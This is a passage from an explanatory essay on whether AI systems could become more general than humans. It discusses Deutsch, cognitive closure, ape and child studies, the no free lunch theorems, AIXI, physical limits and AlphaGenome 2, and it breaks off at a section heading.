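Deutsch accepts that such limits exist. He says that many versions of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities, would take anyone longer than the age of the universe to solve. But he distinguishes a shortage of time or memory from an inability to run a program at all. That distinction matters in the theory of computation, but it matters less when comparing what two systems can learn in a year.

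The fourth step of his argument is meant to remove the shortage, but Patel doubts that people could expand the memory and speed of their brains so easily. Even if they could, the claim would be about what people might become, and an unmodified person could still have a much narrower range than an AI running on better hardware.

Another problem with the argument is that it also applies to chimpanzees. Deutsch told Patel that an ape's brain could in principle run a fully human mind if someone rewired it neuron by neuron. So Turing-completeness can't be what makes people more general than apes, and the difference has to be in what Deutsch calls the software.

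### Universal explainers

Deutsch argues in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* that the software of the human mind makes people "universal explainers", able to explain anything that can be explained. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he thinks people create knowledge by guessing at explanations and then criticising the guesses, and that any thinking machine would have to do much the same. He tentatively assumes that this ability arrives in a single jump.

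Patel asked about a cat that works out how to open a door by jumping on the handle. It had apparently never seen another cat do this, so it seemed to have made a guess and tested it. Deutsch answered that a cat's genes contain sophisticated programs for acting in surroundings that no cat has seen before, and that the next cat in the same position would do the same. People round a campfire can make up a story about a wolf, which he thinks no animal can do.

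Patel then said that 21–24% of American adults scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey, where people struggle with tasks like adding up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could have come up with the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said yes, in principle. He thinks a group that large can't have defective hardware, so what they lack is knowledge, a culture in which that knowledge makes sense, and a reason to want it. He compared them to an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn.

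Patel objected that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families have a correlation of about 0.8, which suggests that brains differ in ways that upbringing doesn't explain. Deutsch replied that twins may share some other trait that affects how adults treat them, and that no researcher has thought to control for it. This is possible, but he did not say what the trait might be.

No test score could settle the disagreement, because Deutsch's claim is about what a person could learn with unlimited time and the right upbringing. He also says that no experiment could refute his belief that all interesting problems are soluble, which he calls a philosophical theory. His universal explainers could still differ enormously in what they learn in a lifetime. A claim about generality should specify the time and other resources available for learning, and with any realistic amount, a system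 could be more general than the most general person.

### Ideas that might be closed to humans

The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes Deutsch's reply that if the brain lacks only speed and memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If the obstacle is something else, Rees is saying that people could never explain part of the world, and Deutsch considers this no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

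The second half of his reply seems hasty. A theory can be natural and still be too hard for a particular kind of brain, as quantum theory is for a chimpanzee. Deutsch would say that humans are different because they can explain things, but that is the point in dispute.

Philosophers call the possibility that Rees describes "cognitive closure". Colin McGinn gave the standard account in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A mind is closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that theory. McGinn thought people are closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness. He argued that people can examine consciousness only by introspection and the brain only by observation, and he saw no other human faculty that could connect the two.

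The linguist Noam Chomsky reached a similar view from biology. He distinguishes problems, which people can hope to solve, from mysteries, which they can't. Rats can learn many mazes, but not one that requires a right turn at every prime-numbered junction, because they can't form the concept of a prime number. Chomsky argues that whatever inborn structure lets humans learn some things easily must also put other things out of reach, just as the genes that let an embryo grow arms stop it from growing wings.

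In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Daniel Dennett objected to the comparison with animals. A monkey understands neither quantum theory nor the questions it answers. But humans have language and can state the questions that are supposed to defeat them. This is a good reply to McGinn, whose example is a question people have asked for centuries, although understanding a question doesn't guarantee that one could understand the answer. Dennett's reply also doesn't rule out mysteries that people can't put into words.

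Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry make a different objection in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017). They distinguish what people find intuitive from what they can represent and investigate. Nobody can picture a curved four-dimensional spacetime, but physicists can describe one in equations and test the predictions. People have used notation, instruments and cooperation to investigate things they can't picture, so we can't infer the limits of science from the limits of an unaided brain.

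One reply to this sort of argument, from the online discussion of Deutsch, is that if a person needs a pencil to follow a proof, the understanding may belong to the person and the pencil together. One participant imagines explaining to himself as a small child how group theory, a branch of algebra, applies to semiconductor physics. The child could learn to manipulate every symbol correctly and still have no idea why he was doing it. The example suggests that an explanation can be too large for a mind even when each step is easy.

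Nobody has a proven example of a theory that humans can't understand, and it's hard to see how anyone could recognise one. But the case for minds more general than ours would hold even without such an example if another mind could learn within a year something that no person can learn in a lifetime.

### Are people specialists?

LeCun's main example is chess, which he says people are terrible at because they can't explore possible moves fast enough or remember enough of them. Goldfeder and colleagues apply this to Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best player in history. They argue that people call him good at chess only because they compare him with other people, since ordinary chess software plays far better and isn't very hard to write.

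Hassabis replied that he is impressed that humans invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. His reply bears more directly on generality than an engine's win over Carlsen, which is evidence only about capability, because the range of things people have learned to do is evidence about breadth. But no single person invented science or the 747, so Hassabis has moved from the abilities of one player to those of a whole civilisation.

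Goldfeder and colleagues have a better argument, based on Moravec's paradox. People find walking easy and chess hard, while the reverse has been true for computers. If people judge difficulty by what evolution equipped them to do, their sense of which abilities are basic or general is unreliable too. This suggests that human abilities are uneven, and that people don't notice because they all share the same strengths and weaknesses.

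In an essay discussed in The New Atlantis, the technology writer Kevin Kelly denies that humans have general-purpose minds and says there is no evidence that animal intelligences can be ranked in a single order. Dogs read human gestures and tones of voice better than chimpanzees do, while crows are much better than dogs at using tools. Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation, which bats do far better than people. Some blind people learn to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, so here too humans have a little of the ability and mainly lack a bat's ears and practice.

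LeCun also makes a counting argument. Suppose an eye has n light sensors, each either on or off, and a brain has to say yes or no to each pattern. There are 2ⁿ patterns and 2^(2ⁿ) ways of sorting them into yes and no. Three sensors give 256 ways, and ten give a number more than 300 digits long. The human optic nerve has about a million fibres, so the brain can learn only a vanishingly small share of the possible sortings.

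The arithmetic is right, but it applies to every possible machine. A computer with B bits of memory can be in at most 2^B states, so it too can hold only a tiny share of the sortings. Almost all the sortings are also patternless lists that nobody would want to learn. The count shows that people aren't universal, but Hassabis had not claimed they were, and it doesn't show that some other system could be much broader over tasks that matter.

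*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, an earlier LessWrong post, also calls humans very far from general, because they would be hopeless at predicting what a randomly chosen complicated program will do. A reader replied that nothing with limited computing power can do that, and asked how humans manage to specialise in hundreds or thousands of fields that evolution never prepared them for, such as chemical engineering and programming. "Specialist" seems the wrong word for a species that does this. LeCun is right that humans have blind spots, but these are compatible with great breadth.

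Another reply to the post suggests that people may have these blind spots because they can learn a new field only by translating it into something their brains already handle well, such as space, movement or social life. If so, a mind with a few more of these built-in abilities could learn things in ways no human can.

### Broader than a chimpanzee

Yudkowsky starts by comparing humans with other species. Bees build hives by instinct and beavers build dams, while a human can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside. Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, but humans learn a far wider variety of things. They are still uneven learners. Walking comes more easily to them than calculus, although calculus is objectively simpler.

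He suspects that a few improvements in the brain made humans better at many tasks at once, because tasks that look different require much of the same mental work. A ship's captain, a smith and a spear fighter all have to plan a sequence of actions and correct their movements as they go. A brain that got better at planning and correction would be better at all three jobs.

Yudkowsky also argues that although minds differ in generality by degrees, something important can still separate humans from chimpanzees, and AI systems could still become more general in a sudden jump. Temperature is similarly a continuum, yet water boils at a particular point on it. Minds differ by degrees because no physically possible mind can solve every problem, and some small specialised programs can solve problems that a superintelligence could not. For example, a hash function turns a text into a code that nobody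 can feasibly turn back into the text. Whoever chose the text can write a tiny program that prints it, while a far more intelligent system without access to that program may never find it.

Generality can come in degrees and still have thresholds. Humans may have made a sharp jump in generality and still be far less general than a system could be. The size of that jump is a separate question, and comparisons of apes with children suggest that much of it didn't come from changes in the individual brain.

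Esther Herrmann and colleagues reported the best-known of these comparisons in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007). They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half, who were too young to read or go to school. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, judging quantities or using a tool. The others were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution an experimenter had demonstrated.

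| Average correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |

The children were clearly ahead only on the social tasks, and the chimpanzees beat them at using a stick to reach a reward. If humans simply had more general intelligence from birth, the children should have been ahead on both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have a special set of social skills for taking part in a culture, and that these skills help them learn everything else.

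Frans de Waal and other primatologists objected that the conditions weren't equal. The experimenters were human, so only the children were tested by their own species, and the children also had a parent nearby. This may have inflated the social gap, but it is less of a problem for the tie on physical tasks. The children's age matters more for that result, because a two-year-old's brain still has years of growth ahead. The tie shows that humans have no early lead in physical reasoning, but it can't show what an adult brain would do without culture.

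On one memory test, a young chimpanzee called Ayumu outscored university students, though he had practiced far more. In Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa's *Working Memory of Numerals in Chimpanzees* (2007), numerals flashed on a touchscreen and were then covered by white squares, which had to be touched in numerical order. When five numerals appeared for about a fifth of a second, Ayumu got around 80% of the trials right and the students only about 40%. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns trained two people on the task in a 2009 study, and both reached Ayumu's level. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans, but they also give no sign of a large human advantage on this task.

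### How much of human breadth comes from culture

If young children reason about objects no better than chimpanzees do, something other than that ability must explain how humans came to build skyscrapers and space probes. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that humans stand out because they copy one another accurately enough for knowledge to build up over generations. Henrich calls the result a collective brain and considers it, rather than the individual mind, the unit of adaptive intelligence.

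One of Henrich's cases is the Burke and Wills expedition, which got stranded in the Australian interior in 1861. The explorers were capable adults in a region where the Yandruwandha people lived well. They learned to eat nardoo, a local fern, but didn't prepare it as the Yandruwandha did, and they wasted away while eating plenty of it. Burke and Wills died, but a third man, John King, survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. In the time they had, the explorers' general intelligence was not enough to reinvent what the Yandruwandha had worked out over many generations.

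Deutsch gives a much longer example, in which people were capable of thought for hundreds of thousands of years but made almost no progress. He blames cultures that suppressed new ideas, while Henrich puts more weight on how slowly knowledge accumulates in small groups. On either account, people with much the same brains later built computers. Deutsch even agrees that the human brain evolved because of the benefits of preserving culture, not of inventing things. This fits poorly with the view that the individual mind is already universal, unless being universal implies very little about what an individual can actually do.

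Culture can't be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees don't acquire it even in human company. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took an infant chimpanzee called Gua into their home and raised her alongside their baby son. She matched or outperformed him on many early tasks but never learned to speak, and the experiment ended after nine months. An individual needs the right sort of brain to benefit from a culture. Researchers can't easily tell how much of human breadth comes from the brain and how much from culture because, as Bakshi points out, humans are the only example of general intelligence available to study.

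The evidence best supports a version of Yudkowsky's position in which the breadth belongs largely to groups. An unaided person has a broader range of abilities than any other animal, but most people master a few fields at most, and nobody has time to learn them all. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* adds that people with computers, and people in organisations, are closer to being general than individuals are. But organisations also have blind spots, partly because their members' incentives conflict.

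A system could be more general than any individual person just by combining skills that different people already have, such as surgery, Mandarin and contract law. To be more general than humanity as a whole, equipped with its tools, it would have to do or learn something that no team of people could manage with all their books and machines. The system itself must not count as one of those machines, since otherwise anything it learned to do would count as something people can do with tools.

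## Does any theorem rule out systems far more general than humans?

No known theorem rules out systems far more general than people, though several rule out a system that succeeds at everything. Sceptics often cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, first for machine learning and then, with William Macready, for search. Other possible barriers come from the theory of computation, physics and a 2026 paper on the definition of AGI.

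### No free lunch

In the learning version, a learner sees the correct answers for some inputs and has to predict the rest. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, writes the result as

E(Φ | d, A) = E(Φ | d, B)

A and B are any two learning algorithms, d is the data both have seen, and Φ is the error on inputs outside that data. E is the expected value when every possible rule connecting inputs to answers is equally likely. The equation holds for most common ways of counting errors.

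To see why, suppose there are three inputs, and a rule gives each a yes or a no. There are 2³ = 8 possible rules, which we assume are equally likely. Two learners see the answers to the first two inputs and guess the third. Repeater guesses the same as the second answer, and Contrarian guesses the opposite.

| First two answers | Rules that still fit | Repeater guesses | Contrarian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
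| yes, yes | yes-yes-yes, yes-yes-no | yes | no |
| yes, no | yes-no-yes, yes-no-no | no | yes |
| no, yes | no-yes-yes, no-yes-no | yes | no |
| no, no | no-no-yes, no-no-no | no | yes |

Whatever the first two answers are, exactly two rules still fit, and they differ only on the third input. Both are equally likely, so either guess has a 50% chance of being right. Over all eight rules, Repeater and Contrarian each get four right. A far more intelligent learner would also get four, because the first two answers carry no information about the third.

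The tie depends on all eight rules being equally likely. Suppose instead that "always yes" and "always no" each have a probability of 1/4, and the other six rules share the remaining half equally. Repeater is then right two-thirds of the time and Contrarian one-third.

In the search version, an algorithm looks for the lowest value of an unknown function by checking one point at a time. Over all possible functions, every algorithm that never checks the same point twice does equally well. Even a program designed to climb finds low points as well as one designed to descend. Igel and Toussaint write in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that a finite set of equally likely problems produces this tie exactly when, for each problem, it also contains every version with the same values shuffled among the points. For a map of a mountain range, every map with the same heights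 rearranged would have to be just as likely as the real one. Igel and Toussaint think practical problems are unlikely to meet this condition. For functions of real numbers, the tie disappears except in a few extreme cases, according to *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014).

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder and colleagues use the no free lunch theorem to argue that definitions of AGI covering every computable task describe something infeasible. They paraphrase the theorem as the claim that no single general-purpose algorithm works best for every problem. This is a fair objection to a system that is best at everything, but a system could be much more general than people without being best at everything.

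The theorem also applies to brains. If every rule were equally likely, a person would predict unseen answers no better than a chimpanzee or a coin flip. Anyone who thinks humans are more general than chimpanzees has therefore rejected the uniform average over rules as a measure of generality, and can't consistently use it to deny that a machine could be more general than humans.

### Finite energy and endless tasks

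Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from limited resources that Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence and Morris and colleagues' definition of AGI are infeasible. If a system divides a fixed amount of energy equally among n tasks, each task's share approaches zero as n grows. A system that puts all its energy into a finite set of tasks will do better on those tasks.

The arithmetic assumes that each task needs its own share. But a child who learns column multiplication can then multiply infinitely many pairs of numbers, and needs extra time only for each calculation. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share an underlying structure.

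The argument also assumes that every task matters equally. If the first task has weight 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, the first ten account for 99.9% of the total. The weights in the Legg-Hutter score also add up to a finite total, so a finite number of environments accounts for nearly all of it.

A system doesn't need to handle infinitely many tasks to be broader than humanity, since ten times a finite range is still finite. Goldfeder and colleagues want AI that can learn to exceed humans at any human task and can also learn useful tasks outside the human domain. If generality includes what a system can learn, their goal is a system more general than people, though they refuse to call it general. Their argument does show that extra breadth may involve a trade-off. The size of that trade-off depends on how much the tasks have in common, which no theorem establishes.

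### Why real learners beat chance

The main reply to no free lunch is that real problems are nothing like a uniform sample of all possible problems. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, make this precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the program-length measure that also sets the Legg-Hutter weights. Nearly all random data is incompressible, so an average over all possible datasets is almost entirely an average over noise. The chance that a program can shorten a random string by 21 bits or more is at most about one in a million, however long the string is.

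Goldblum and colleagues prove their own no free lunch theorem for this noise. If the labels in a large dataset are random, almost certainly no classifier can fit them much better than chance unless it is large enough to store a good part of them. But in their experiments, trained neural networks compressed the real labels of most of the tables and image collections to far fewer bits than a plain list would take.

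In another experiment, Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays. They turned each row into a small image and gave it to a convolutional network, a type designed for photographs. The rows have no spatial structure, but the network still predicted well, mostly because of its bias toward simple solutions.

They also tested language models on number sequences generated by formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for it got longer. Untrained GPT-2 networks with random weights also tended to produce simple sequences, so this bias doesn't come only from training data.

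Simplicity helps because there are few simple candidates. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) notes that at most 2ᵏ predictors can have descriptions of k bits or fewer, so there are at most about a thousand predictors of up to 10 bits. The chance that any of them would fit 30 random yes-or-no labels is less than one in a million, so a 10-bit predictor that fits 30 real labels probably reflects a real pattern.

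A learner that prefers simplicity can still learn complex ideas. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats learning as a trade-off between the length of a model and the number of bits needed to record the data with its help. A short model gives the smallest total when there is little data, but as data accumulates, a longer and more accurate model saves more bits in recording the data than its extra length adds.

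This reply leaves much of Wolpert's point unanswered. He says that such work simply assumes that short programs are more likely, which is consistent with his theorem. A learner beats others only if the world is non-uniform in a way that suits that learner. If most rules alternated between yes and no, Contrarian would beat Repeater. Wolpert also proves that all search algorithms tie again when their performance is averaged over every possible set of odds.

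So the success of simple solutions is a fact about the world, and a learner that relies on it is making an assumption that could be false. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) calls a simplicity bias a substantive assumption and points out that which models count as simple depends on the language used to describe them. The Legg-Hutter score has the same problem because it depends on the choice of reference machine.

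*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) also questions what the experiments measure, because compression may reveal only repetition and predictable frequencies, a much weaker kind of order than having a short program. For example, a short program can generate the digits of pi, but an ordinary file compressor finds no pattern in them. Goldblum and colleagues concede that transformers, the networks behind current language models, do a limited amount of computation per input and so can't carry out many simple algorithms.

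People had collected all the real datasets in these experiments, so the results are good evidence that one learner can cover many human interests, but weaker evidence about tasks that humans can't do. The reply shows that the no free lunch theorems don't rule out systems far more general than humans, but it doesn't show how far beyond humans a learner could get.

### The top of the Legg-Hutter scale

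AIXI, the mathematical agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, works in a loop and relies on the purest form of the same assumption of simplicity.

1. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world, and starts with the Legg-Hutter weights.
2. After each observation and reward, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so hypotheses that predicted the result well gain weight.
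3. It calculates the total future reward it can expect from each possible plan, averaged over the weighted hypotheses.
4. It takes the first action of the best plan and then repeats the process.

AIXI explores without a separate instruction to do so. It tries an unfamiliar lever if what it learns is likely to bring enough reward later, and it stops experimenting when it no longer expects further information to increase its total reward.

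*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent can expect more reward on average under those weights. But AIXI doesn't get the highest reward in every environment, and a specialised algorithm may beat it on a particular benchmark.

No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to compute what every possible program does, including programs that run forever without producing anything. Turing proved that no program can always identify these. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that ran the checker on its own code and then did the opposite of the result, stopping if the result was "runs forever" and running forever otherwise, so the checker would be wrong about that program.

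Programmers can get round this by considering only programs up to a certain length and stopping each one after a fixed number of steps. Genewein and colleagues say such approximations improve with more computing power, but that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains. There are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs of up to 100 bits, about the length of a dozen typed characters. A machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about 80,000 years, and each extra bit would double the time. Planning adds to the computation, since an agent with 10 possible actions at each step has 10²⁰ different plans for its next 20 steps. More sophisticated approximations are also a long way from practical use.

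Programs can approach AIXI's score but never reach it, so there is no best possible program. We also can't use AIXI to tell how far above humans a program could score, because the human score is unknown.

### Limits on any physical system

Yudkowsky's hash example is the clearest case of a task that no general system can master. If the text behind the hash is a random 256-bit string and the hash function has no exploitable weakness, anyone without the program that prints the string must search about 10⁷⁷ possibilities. At a billion billion guesses a second, a full search would take more than 10⁵¹ years.

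A superintelligence could avoid the search only by inspecting that program or tricking its owner. People can make up any number of such tasks, so no physical system can be the best at everything. But humans can't recover the strings either, so the example doesn't show that machines must stay at the human level.

Many ordinary problems also become unmanageable in their hardest cases. A planning problem with 60 facts that can each be true or false has more than 10¹⁸ possible situations, and every extra fact doubles the number. Goldfeder and colleagues infer that there is no reason to expect broad generality to take little computation, though they add that planning is still possible in practice. Genewein and colleagues similarly note that limits of this kind often concern the worst case, and that approximate solutions often take far less computation. For example, a delivery company can use a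 good route without knowing that it is the shortest.

Some questions have no general method of solution, however much time is available. Turing's result about programs that run forever is one example. Another is Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor disprovable. If brains are computers of a sort, these limits apply to both people and machines. Genewein and colleagues mention one dissenter, the physicist Roger Penrose, who has proposed that consciousness may depend on physics that no computer can simulate. If he is right and that physics also helps people think, humans might be able to do things that no AI running on ordinary computers can. Few researchers accept the proposal, and even if it were true, it wouldn't rule out machines that are broader than humans in other ways.

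Experiments impose a different kind of limit. A medical trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, even if a machine can analyse the results in a second. Simulation helps only where it is accurate enough, and organisms, economies and the weather are hard to simulate well. A more capable system could choose better experiments and run more at once, but would still have to wait for the results. Building things also takes time and energy, and no measurement is perfectly precise.

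The laws of physics limit computation. Signals can't travel faster than light, and a region with finite size and energy can hold only a finite amount of information. By Landauer's principle, erasing a bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain uses about 20 watts, which is enough for at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. A one-gigawatt data centre has 50 million times as much power, so its limit is 50 million times higher. The energy limit therefore allows far more computation than one brain can do, though 50 million times as many erasures wouldn't necessarily make a system 50 million times broader.

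Genewein and colleagues admit that limits like these don't easily show which particular abilities are possible. The speed of light and the limits of proof, for example, don't settle whether a machine could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

### Is generality only relative?

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Angshul Majumdar instead asks whether "AGI" has any absolute meaning. Majumdar defines AGI as a relation between an agent, a family of tasks, the probability of each task, a performance measure and a resource budget. An agent must meet nine conditions, including breadth, quick learning, transfer from old tasks to new ones, robustness and accurate confidence in its own answers.

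His first theorem shows that an agent can qualify as AGI under one set of task probabilities and fail under another. The proof compares a test made up entirely of a task the agent does well with one made up entirely of a task it does badly. The theorem is correct, and it is a good reason to ask which tasks someone means when they claim to have built AGI. But not every comparison depends on the task probabilities, because a system that is better at every task scores higher under any of them.

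Majumdar also says that an arbitrarily small change in the task probabilities can make an agent lose its status, as long as there is some task it fails. His theorem doesn't support this in general. Suppose an agent may fail up to 5% of the time. If it never fails now, more than 5% of the probability has to move to tasks it can't do before it loses its status. If it already fails 4% of the time, a shift of just over 1% is enough. An arbitrarily small shift is enough only for agents already at the limit. A related theorem on robustness has a similar problem, because its proof works only if the standard allows no failures.

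The theorem on transfer limits the expected gap between an agent's average score on the tasks it learned from and its average score on new tasks drawn with the same probabilities. This is a weaker result than the one in the paper's summary, which is that the theorem rules out unbounded generalisation with finite resources. The gap is at most √(2I/n), where n is the number of tasks the agent learned from and I measures how much information it absorbed from them. With I = 50 and n = 10,000, the gap is at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem therefore concerns how far one can trust a measured score, and it would allow an agent to score very well on both old and new tasks.

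Majumdar claims that no program, including the agent itself, can reliably certify which agents are AGI. The argument rests on Rice's theorem, which states that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. But Rice's theorem concerns programs that may run forever, and Majumdar's agents must work within a budget. If there are finitely many tasks and each attempt has a time limit, a tester can in principle run them all, so it is doubtful that the theorem applies.

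Even if the claim held, it would rule out only a test that works for every agent. No program can decide for every program whether it sorts lists correctly, but programmers have written many sorting programs and proved them correct. Similarly, a system could be far more general than humans even if no universal test for generality exists. Majumdar says that his framework is not an argument against progress in AI, and his theorems place no upper limit on what an agent can do.

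### Room above humans

These results rule out a perfect generalist, but none of them depends on how general humans are. A proof that machines must stop near the human level would have to show either that brains can do something machines can't, or that the resources needed for extra breadth rise steeply just beyond the human range. Penrose's idea is a speculative attempt to show the first. The worst-case results on planning and search show that the resources needed rise steeply with the size of the problem, but they give no reason to expect the rise to become prohibitive near the human level.

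Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence. They base this mainly on engineering advantages, such as faster processing, larger memories and the ability to copy a trained system, rather than on a theorem. A shortage of data, money or good ideas could still stop progress long before it reaches any mathematical limit.

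## What could make a system broader than any person?

Researchers have suggested several ways for an AI system to become broader than any person. It could learn directly from data that people have no sense for, write specialised algorithms for itself or hold far more in working memory. Many copies of it could pool their experience or work together as an organisation, and it could help design its own successors. Some of these would let a system solve problems that no person can, while others would mainly make it faster.

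One way to tell whether a mechanism adds breadth or only speed is to imagine giving a person more time. If someone with books, pen and paper could do the same task in a forty-year career, the mechanism has only added speed. If forty years wouldn't be enough, it has taken the system beyond one person's range, though not necessarily beyond the range of humanity with its tools.

### What counts as far above human

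In a Google DeepMind report published in June 2026 and revised in November, Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system about as intelligent as one median person on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first such system to be superhuman at many of those tasks, since current models already are. They use "artificial superintelligence" for a system that is superhuman at virtually all tasks of human interest.

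Their standard for superintelligence is based on a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence should reliably outperform such a group in a tenth of the time or less. Twenty thousand experts would put in 200,000 years of work, or 5,000 forty-year careers. The 2010 limit prevents the group from building a superintelligence and using it for the task.

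A system could meet this standard without having more breadth than humanity, as is true of superintelligence in general. Genewein and colleagues also consider a stricter definition, under which adding a large group of people to the system would make almost no difference to its general intelligence. That is closer to a claim about breadth, because people would then have no ability that the system lacked. The researchers decide against this definition, partly because it makes people sound obsolete when people would still have to direct the system towards results they found worthwhile.

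The same report lists six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow with more computing power. The last column of the table applies the forty-year test to each advantage.

| Advantage | What it allows | Effect on range |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Reading several books in seconds | Mainly speed |
| Processing speed | Faster reasoning, or many lines of reasoning at once | Mainly speed |
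| Working memory and memorisation | Memorising large parts of the internet | Wider, for problems with too many parts for a person to keep in mind |
| Independence from hardware | Moving to a better computer, perhaps even while running | None directly |
| Exact copying | Starting many copies of a trained system, with everything it has learned | None, unless the copies go on to learn different things |
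| Sharing of experience | Training one copy on what others have recorded | Wider, if one system can absorb many careers' worth of practice |

### Data that people have no sense for

People can't see or hear what a stretch of DNA does. Nearly all the cells in a body have the same DNA but use different parts of it, and most of the variants researchers have linked to disease lie outside the genes, in stretches that help control when genes are active. A single changed letter can therefore matter in one type of cell but not in another.

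Google DeepMind released AlphaGenome 2, a model that predicts such effects, in November 2026. Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues describe it in *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*. The model takes a million letters of human or mouse DNA and a description of a tissue, cell type or cell state. It predicts what laboratory instruments would measure in those cells, such as how active each gene is and which parts of the DNA are open to the cell's machinery. To estimate what a mutation does, researchers run the model on the DNA with and without the changed letter and compare the results.

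The first AlphaGenome, which Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues presented in *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (2026), also read a million letters at a time. But it had trained mostly on data from whole tissues and had trouble telling similar cell types apart. For the new version, Gayoso and colleagues added data from single cells. They trained eight models, then trained another to reproduce their average prediction on randomly mutated DNA. They then linked that model to a collection of 107 million profiles of gene activity in individual human cells. The model can now make predictions for a cell state that was not in its training data, given a sample of gene activity from such cells.

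In a test on 28 types of immune cell, AlphaGenome 2 found 30% of the variants that change gene activity, while a version of its predecessor adapted to the test found 16%, according to *ИИ от Google DeepMind научился находить мутации, которые запускают болезни* (2026), a Russian news report. Gayoso and colleagues claim that the share found doubled at 90% precision, meaning that about nine in ten of the variants the model picks out are causes. The model also identified a variant involved in inflammatory bowel disease, which makes a distant gene, ETS2, overactive in certain immune cells of the gut. Researchers had already published that mechanism, so this result checked the model against a known answer.

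These are the company's own results, and the model still missed 70% of the causal variants. Outside tests of the first AlphaGenome have had mixed results. Ben Lehner, a Cambridge researcher who tried it but had no part in building it, says in AFP's *Google unveils AI tool probing mysteries of human genome* that it performs very well. But *Identifying severe COVID-19 risk variants modulating enhancer reporter activity in lung cells* found that its predicted changes in gene activity had almost no relation to the effects measured in a laboratory test. The predictions were barely better than chance at separating variants with an effect from those without one. Such tests take DNA out of its natural setting in the cell, which may explain part of the mismatch. Models of this type also work only on local or regional stretches of DNA, as *MUSS* (2026) points out, and a million letters is about 0.03%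 of the human genome.

Even so, the ability is outside any one person's range. Spending a minute on each of the 107 million cell profiles would take a person about 200 years without sleep. DeepMind has also published predictions for all nine billion possible single-letter changes in the human genome, according to ABC Color's *Google presenta una versión mejorada de su IA* (2026). A person couldn't reliably make even one of these predictions by looking at the letters, so the system's advantage is not only speed.

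AlphaGenome 2 is a specialised system that can't write a letter or plan a journey. Like AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, it shows that machines can learn from data that people can't interpret directly. A general system that has many such abilities itself and can use them when thinking about other subjects is still hypothetical.

### Algorithms made to order

A system might add new abilities to itself without waiting for engineers, as in Yudkowsky's programming example. People have no instinct for programming, so they write code with parts of the brain that evolved for seeing and hearing, and he thinks this is one reason they do it badly. An AI that could rewrite its own code might give itself an algorithm designed for programming and then easily write bug-free code. It could do the same in any other field its existing abilities were poorly suited to.

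Writing code with fewer bugs would make a system more capable rather than broader, since people can already program. The argument supports greater breadth only if human brains are so poorly suited to some fields that forty years of study wouldn't be enough to learn them. Reading raw DNA is a plausible example. If a system found that it couldn't read raw DNA, gathered the data and trained a new part of itself to do it, the system would have become broader through its own work.

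Parts of this process already exist. Genewein and colleagues mention FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems in which a language model proposes programs and an automatic scorer selects which to develop further. These systems have found new mathematical constructions and algorithms. Language models also write and run small programs to do calculations. In both cases the new algorithm stays outside the network. Yudkowsky's further step, in which the algorithm would become part of how the system thinks, remains conjecture.

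Specialised algorithms also have a drawback. Genewein and colleagues explain that built-in assumptions make learning faster but usually limit what a system can eventually learn. An algorithm built around the regularities of DNA would be little help with poetry. A system would therefore have to keep a general way of learning alongside the specialised algorithms it added, or each improvement would make it narrower.

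### Larger memories and shared experience

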